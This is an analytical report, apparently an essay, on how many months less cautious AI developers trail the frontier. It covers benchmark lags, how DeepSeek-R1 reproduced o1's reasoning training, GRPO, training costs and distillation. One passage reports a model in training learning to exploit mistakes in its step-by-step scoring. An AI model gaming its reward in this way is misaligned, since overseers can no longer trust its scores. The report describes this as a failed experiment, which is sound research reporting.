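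All these figures measure how old a capability level was when a follower reached it. Followers may take longer to reach the level that leaders have today. scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's trend was steeper and pointed to late December 2026, a lag of about eight and a half months. These forecasts assume that the trends continue, so they are less reliable than lags that have already been observed.

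### The size of the lag

Most published estimates concern Chinese models or open-weight models, and neither group is the same as the less cautious developers. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores to estimate how many months each developer trails, including Moonshot, which has no safety grade. The lower number of months is measured from the release of the first frontier model that outscored the follower's model, and the higher number from the release of the last frontier model that the follower's model beat.

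| Developer | Best model by the end of July 2026 | Released | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 153.9 | 6.9–7.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul 2026 | 154.3 | 6.9–7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 31 Jul 2026 | 154.4 | 7.6–8.4 |
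| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 Apr 2026 | 142.5 | 16.3–19.5 |

The two American developers, xAI and Meta, were further behind the frontier than Moonshot and Alibaba and about level with Z.ai and DeepSeek. Mistral, which has the worst safety grade, was more than a year behind. So most of the less cautious developers trail closely, but there is no sign that the least careful trail most closely.

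A lag measured at release also understates the average lag over time, because the lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases something better. Epoch AI calculated the average lag for Chinese models from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the most recent leading American model that was no more than one point better. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

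Open-weight models seem to be much closer to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. These figures are about half the average lag for Chinese models, which is odd because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The difference is partly because Meta's Llama models counted as open-weight but not as Chinese, and Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model in July 2024.

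The rest probably comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For 2026, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, especially to models whose scores are least certain. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six. Open-weight models were also eight points behind on average, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so six months is the better summary for 2026.

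CAISI's two most recent estimates of general capability each cover a single model. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The ECI supports that figure, since V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2. That puts it about six months behind, a slightly shorter lag than the ECI gives. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3 covers only hacking ability, so it doesn't give a lag for general capability.

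### Public tests and private tests

Followers look closest to the leading developers on the tests they choose to report. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI, which committed to a set of tests before seeing any results, estimated that V4 Pro trailed by eight months.

Two software tests account for some of the difference. In SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, models fix real bugs from well-known open-source projects. V4 Pro scored 74%, Opus 4.6 79% and GPT-5.5 81%. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. V4 Pro was also well behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles whose questions are only partly secret, scoring 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% and GPT-5.5's 79%. All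 three models scored between 92% and 100% on three sets of competition mathematics, so those tests could hardly distinguish between them.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it at 42% on PortBench, far below the four-month-old Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

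Earlier, in November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 93% on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, against 92% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to work through a codebase step by step, it scored 56%, behind GPT-5 at 63% and the older Claude Opus 4 at 67%. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so secrecy can't fully explain the gap. Followers also seem to be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions.

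The broadest comparison of public and private tests is *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 analysis that uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open-weight models took to reach each target after a closed model first did. The lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

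This method tends to give longer lags than comparing whole models. Suppose closed models reach 30% on a test in January, 35% in March and 40% in May, and an open-weight model passes all three scores at once in December. The lags are 11, nine and seven months, an average of nine, although the new model matches closed models that are only seven months old. But the analysts used the same method on public and private benchmarks, so it does not explain the difference between them.

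The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models tune more heavily to public tests or fail to keep the test questions out of their training data. Epoch AI also considers this plausible and warns that its own estimates may therefore be too short. Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop on the revised Artificial Analysis index is weaker evidence for this, because the tasks changed too.

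Private tests may exaggerate the lag, though. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to avoid sending secret questions to the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. *How far behind are open models?* also notes that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate OpenAI's scores. Neither objection applies to PortBench, because CAISI wrote the test itself and ran V4 Pro on processors it rented, after reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. An eight-month lag for V4 Pro is therefore more believable than a two-month one. The true lag on real work could be longer still, because developers prepare even for private tests by training on similar tasks.

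### Spending limits and unreleased models

Test results also depend on how many tokens or dollars a model may use on each task. CAISI capped models at one million tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, with some kinds of token counting for more than others. A cap on tokens hurts models that need long chains of reasoning, and scaling01 judges that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. A cap on dollars would help followers' models, because followers usually charge less per token. The best limit depends on what the results are for. A hospital with a fixed budget should care about performance per dollar, whereas a government worried about a determined attacker should care about what a model can do with almost no limit.

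The measured lag also depends on which models count as the leaders. Much of the ECI's frontier consists of OpenAI's Pro models, which use extra computation on every answer. Without them, K3 falls between GPT-5.4 and the standard GPT-5.5, and its lag drops from about five months to between 2.8 and 4.4 months. Even the wording of a prompt affects scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and the model's scores on those problems were 5–10% lower without it.

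Counting unreleased models, by contrast, mostly widens the gap. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability. If a follower matches Fable 5 six months after its release, it will be more than nine months behind what Anthropic had internally. Followers also have unreleased models, so the gap widens only by the difference between Anthropic's release delay and theirs. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month, which is a reasonable guess.

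This correction doesn't always apply. Mythos Preview did not change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was far behind it and still had to be compared with models from February and March. But Mythos Preview did widen K3's gap to the best existing model, which lengthened the forward-looking lag.

### Whether the gap has changed since January 2025

On the ECI, the gap between Chinese and American models widened from January 2025 to March 2026 and then narrowed, ending slightly wider than it began. The table uses the earlier method and Epoch AI's data for every Chinese model since DeepSeek-R1 that raised China's best score by at least a point.

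| Released | Model | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 5.1 | 5.3–8.5 |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Mar 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9.2 | 7.8–9.7 |
| Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 7.7 | 4.6–6.0 |
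| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

The rise to March 2026 is fairly convincing because the gap in points roughly tripled. Using a different method, *How far behind are open models?* also found that the lag for open-weight models was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

The comparison between R1 and K3 is much less certain. K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom, its lag would be more than seven months, and at the top it could be less than three. So it is safer to say that K3 brought the gap back to near its early 2025 size than to say whether K3's lag was smaller than R1's.

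Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, which also suggests that the gap widened slightly, but this is weak evidence. The first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months, and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. This may partly reflect a change in the tests, because the results for GLM-5.2 left out the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly.

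Many commentators saw K3 as a turning point. Axios wrote that American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. The newsletter Interconnects thought K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, and Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts were talking about weeks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cited a Mozilla report that put the gap at four months. The Interconnects range fits the ECI well, but a gap of weeks is plausible only on measures such as Artificial Analysis' index, where scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind.

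K3 also may not have broken the existing trend. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on the line that earlier Chinese models had followed. On that reading, the gap shrank in July partly because no American company had moved the frontier far since GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April; Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point.

The newest evidence is mixed. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3 on the older version of Artificial Analysis' index, but on the revised version the gap was 12 points. People who wanted to run the model themselves had to wait until its weights came out on 4 November, 12 days after the launch.

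EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) cites another new measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model after 93 days. The article doesn't name that model or explain what counts as a match, so the figure deserves little weight. On the same index, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached the level of Fable 5 after 177 days. These lags of three to six months are close to what the ECI showed in July, which suggests that followers have kept pace with the leaders since then but have not caught up.

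## How followers reproduce advances from published research and open models

Followers can stay within months of the frontier partly because they don't have to repeat all the research behind it. Some of what a leader learns helps rivals that didn't pay for the research, which economists call a spillover. Followers can also train on text from a leader's model, but they can reproduce many advances without doing so.

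The process usually starts when one company releases a model that can do something new, which shows its rivals that the effort can succeed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one had. Rivals then find clues about the method in the announcement, interviews with researchers and the model's behaviour, and can rule out many approaches. Published papers supply algorithms, open-weight models give rivals something to test them on, and people who change employers know from experience what worked. The follower therefore avoids paying for many of the leader's failed experiments.

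Followers can reproduce most of an advance from very little information. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat every other program at predicting the shapes of proteins, but outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small team of academics had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. They did this without the full details of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out.

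### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case in language models is the reasoning model. Before answering, it writes out a long chain of thought in which it works through the problem, checks its steps and sometimes changes its approach. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and compared it with a version of o1 that was 34 days old.

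OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, disclosed the general idea behind the model. The company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought, and accuracy rose steadily both with more training and with more time to think about each question. The announcement included several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples. It also showed how much there was to gain, reporting that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and o1 solved 74%.

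OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, how it scored the answers or how much computing power it used. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the hope of using the chains to monitor the model.

Three of o1's researchers later gave more clues in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, where they discussed the model's use of backtracking. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, concluded that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to search for a solution within its chain of thought, and that it did not run a separate search program while answering.

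DeepSeek was unusually well prepared to use these clues. It had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview, and was about to finish V3, a strong pretrained model. It still had to find out which of several plausible methods worked, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes some that did not.

DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but no more accurate. DeepSeek got good results only with larger models, including a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba.

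DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer. Steps were hard to define and even harder to judge as correct or incorrect, and the model being trained learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Another attempt used tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and keeps the promising ones. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a model good enough to identify the promising ones.

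A follower can avoid only the failures it knows about. OpenAI may have run into the same dead ends as DeepSeek, but it hadn't published them, so DeepSeek had to find them again at its own expense.

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It took the pretrained version of V3, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for correct results in the right format. It put no other constraints on the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also started to write longer answers and go back over its work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

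DeepSeek's R1-Zero model gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To fix these problems, DeepSeek added worked examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and further rounds of training, producing R1.

R1 matched o1 in mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on the AIME) and nearly matched it in competitive programming. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and by more on a test of short factual questions (30% against 47%). One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had reproduced o1's reasoning training on a base model with less knowledge.

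It is harder to say how much DeepSeek needed o1. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 was out, so the model could not have been trained on o1's text. After this training, it scored 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned in the usual way. So the method works without o1's outputs. (V3's training data did include web pages with many answers from earlier OpenAI models.) But the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek would have put as much effort into reasoning so soon if OpenAI had not shown that the effort was worthwhile.

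### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like other kinds of reinforcement learning, it has to determine whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The usual method at the time was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO gets its expectation from a second model, the critic, which predicts the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model in training. The reward is also hard to predict from a partial answer when the chain of thought is long, because the model may later reverse itself.

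GRPO does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. For R1, each group had 16 answers. If answer *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where *G* is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training then changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much the model gains from a large change in one update, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

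Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If 12 answers are correct instead, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. The algorithm therefore gives a correct answer more weight when fewer of the answers are correct.

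If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs many problems that its model can solve some of the time, and a reliable way to check the answers. DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. A follower that knows the formula still has to build or buy a similar collection.

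GRPO's main benefit is that it saves resources. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and found that PPO did much worse with its default settings but almost as well after careful tuning. So GRPO probably made R1 cheaper and easier to train, but a follower without it could have used PPO. Researchers were still using GRPO in May 2026, when *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) described the version with rewards of 0 and 1.

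### What R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 computing operations to train R1, and that OpenAI used about 4 × 10^25 to train o1. For the o1 figure, which it calls speculative, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little computation.

Most of R1's training compute comes from pretraining V3. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* multiplies these figures: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put the cost of the reasoning stage at about 20% of the cost of pretraining, and the costs that DeepSeek later published imply about 5%.

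The tenfold difference between R1 and o1 therefore comes mostly from the difference between their pretrained models, V3 and GPT-4o. It is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek did the reasoning training more cheaply than OpenAI.

DeepSeek spent more on developing R1 than the $6 million widely cited in January 2025, when the popular claim was that it had done for that amount what cost American companies billions. The figure was rounded from $5.58 million, DeepSeek's estimate for training V3. The reasoning stage cost another $294,000, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself. The total of about $5.9 million may well be accurate for the runs that produced R1, but it excludes salaries, data, earlier models and failed experiments. The $294,000 also excludes the trials on a model of about 30 billion parameters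 that led DeepSeek to go ahead with the full-sized one.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" for this reason. The same distinction applies to American companies. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only expense.

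The full cost of R1 is not public. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He accepted that V3 was cheaper than comparable American models, but argued that the difference was roughly what one should expect, because he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year and V3 came out months after the models it resembled. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so his estimates deserve some caution. But even if they are wrong, a research programme costs more than a single training run.

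Amodei also argued that R1 appeared at an unusually good time for followers. Reasoning training was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. He expected this period to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. Reasoning training also took little compute for other models of the time. The reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 chip-hours, close to R1's total of 147,000. The gap between Chinese and American models widened over the following 14 months, as Amodei's argument implies, before Kimi K3 narrowed it again. R1 is therefore good evidence that followers can copy a new method quickly while it is cheap, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with methods that are expensive from the start.

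### Borrowing in both directions

Followers also develop techniques of their own, such as GRPO and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's record of earlier tokens to save memory. Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1, but he called V3's engineering innovative. He singled out its memory savings and its use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. He predicted that American companies would adopt any of these techniques they had not already discovered. It is hard to check whether they did, because the leaders publish little about how they train their models.

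Borrowing is easier to see in products. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. These companies start with a finished model rather than just an idea, and someone else has paid for the training.

Chinese developers borrow from one another too. The newsletter AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* collected off-the-record accounts from people in the Chinese industry in early 2026. Some said Moonshot and Z.ai had built recent models on DeepSeek's open releases. One said that months of experiments at their own company could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next model.

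These accounts are unverified, and "built on" may be too strong. According to Nvidia's documentation, Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's own K2 base model, trained further on about 15 trillion tokens. If so, Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it did not start from DeepSeek's weights.

AI Proem's sources also described a market in second-hand training data. A leader might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the seller could not offer to anyone else for one or two months. After that, followers could buy part of the set for $1–2 million. If this is common, part of the followers' lag is simply the exclusivity period in these contracts.

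Whether this borrowing favours followers depends on who has more to learn and who can use it better. Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower. The leader's private discoveries make its computing power four times as productive, and the follower's different discoveries make its own twice as productive. The leader's effective advantage is 10 × 4/2, or twentyfold. If each learns everything the other knows, and the gains multiply, both become eight times as productive and the advantage falls to tenfold. Sharing helps the follower here because the leader had more to teach, but it can't reduce the advantage below the original gap in computing power.

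Sharing may favor the leader. A follower that publishes its weights and methods lets the leader use them but still has to guess at what the leader keeps secret. Epoch AI noted that some innovations, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring larger gains at larger scale, so a leader working at larger scale benefits more from the same idea.

Staff move in both directions as well. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but leading companies can pay more. Epoch AI put the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. It also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, other leading companies may benefit most quickly from a leader's breakthrough.

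Spillovers probably help followers on balance, because leaders have discovered more of the important methods. But the advantage is smaller than it looks from R1 alone, and Epoch AI doubted that it could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Whether spillovers and training on leaders' outputs could together make up for that shortage is a separate question.

### What copying cannot remove

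Even a follower that learns a leader's method on the day of release has to train a model with it. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new run might take, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Advances that developers can add to an existing model should spread faster than those that require a new one. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had, so the main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took only 198 and about 80 hours, or less than 12 days together. If OpenAI's advance had been a better way to pretrain, DeepSeek would have had to repeat something like V3's 55-day pretraining run.

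Followers still spend most of their research computing budget on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models. The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns of the table apply Denain and Wu's percentages to each company's total.

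| Company | Period | Research computing | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

If followers could skip most of the exploration, final runs should take up a much larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits this to some extent. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but about 41 times as much on everything else, which includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Z.ai fits much less well. OpenAI spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else, so Z.ai seems to have run a smaller version of the same kind of research programme.

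The evidence is thin in both cases. Most of the figures for final runs are estimates with wide margins of error. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12% without them, although that calculation leaves Hailuo's experiments in the total. A low share also doesn't prove that copying saves little, because a follower could use the savings to run different experiments. But the figures do show that these two companies did more than read the leaders' papers and train a model from them.

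Followers also need chips, which copying doesn't supply. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, more than 11 times the combined research computing budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax in the table. The leaders' budgets have grown quickly since. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, although that includes the cost of serving customers. Better methods let a follower do more with each chip, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Some companies get around the limits by renting chips abroad or smuggling them.

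Among less cautious developers, the chip shortage holds back the Chinese followers specifically. xAI and Meta face no export controls at home, and xAI had enough computing power when it trained Grok 4. They can read the same papers and hire from the same companies, yet in July 2026 both were further behind the frontier than Moonshot.

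## How distillation transfers capability from one model to another

A follower can learn from a leader's papers and also from its model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A follower can try the same with a rival's model, but usually sees much less of what the teacher computes.

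### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress large, slow models into ones small and fast enough to serve many users. They pointed out that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model that learns those ratios learns something about how the teacher model generalises, which it could not get from the label "BMW" alone.

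Language models choose among words in the same way. The model computes a score *z*ᵢ for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so the unlikely words have more influence on training. The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

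*L* = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ) + *w* × (−log *q*\*)

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature *T*, and *q*\* is the student's probability for the correct word at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues got the best results with a small weight *w* on the correct word. The factor *T*² is there because a higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student by roughly that much.

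Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", and the only candidates are "cup", "mug" and "shoe". The teacher's scores are 6, 3 and 0. The student's are 6, 0 and 3, so its scores for "mug" and "shoe" are swapped.

| Word | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 3 | Student, *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 95.0% | 95.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| mug | 4.7% | 0.2% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
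| shoe | 0.2% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

If the next word is "cup", the ordinary loss is −log 0.95, or 0.05, for both models, so it does not reflect the student's mistake. The sum over all three words at *T* = 3 does reflect it, because it is 0.99 for this student and would be 0.83 for one that matched the teacher exactly. Training the student to reduce this sum makes "mug" more likely and "shoe" less likely.

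In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it learned to match the large network's outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single parameter by hand, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

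### Training on the teacher's text

Someone who uses a model through an API usually receives its text but not the full set of probabilities behind each word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes most of what people now call distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, and its loss is

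*L* = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability that the student gives to that token.

With enough text, training on sampled text has the same effect as matching the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines, sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. A thousand samples from the teacher in the example would contain about 950 cups, 47 mugs and two shoes, so the student could learn the right proportions. Ten samples would probably contain no mugs at all. The API user has to make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

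The developer starts with a set of prompts, usually in areas where the student model is weak. The teacher model generates answers to each prompt, often several, ideally with the reasoning included. The developer then removes bad answers. This is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but harder for essays or advice. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers and finally trains it with reinforcement learning.

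Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. Epoch AI noted that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on more than 3,000 times as many. But returns diminish quickly. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on worked answers to 400,000 prompts, and it scored 60% on the AIME mathematics exam. The company estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts.

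### Using the teacher as a grader

A student trained only on the teacher's answers learns only from situations the teacher encounters. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and in a long answer the errors compound. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in.

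The alternative is to have the student write the answers and the teacher grade each one against a list of criteria. The grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This can work with text alone.

A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can get much more detailed feedback through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token that the student writes. The reward for token *t* is

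*r*ₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ) − log *q*(*y*ₜ)

where *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token, given the text so far. In the coffee example at *T* = 1, the reward is −3 if the student writes "shoe", +3 if it writes "mug" and 0 if it writes "cup". Training on these rewards reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text that the student itself produces.

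Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how much computation on-policy distillation can save. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.0% on the AIME after fine-tuning on teachers' answers. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours to raise it to 67.6%. Thinking Machines got a similar result, going from 60% to 70% with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation it estimated more fine-tuning would need.

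These savings exclude the cost of training the teacher. They are also hard to get from a closed model, because the method needs the teacher's probability for each token in the student's answer. The teacher is therefore usually the developer's own model or an open-weight one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Z.ai used on-policy distillation for GLM-5.

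### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to distill ChatGPT looked much more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly ones ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 15, down from 20 before the training and far below ChatGPT's 31.

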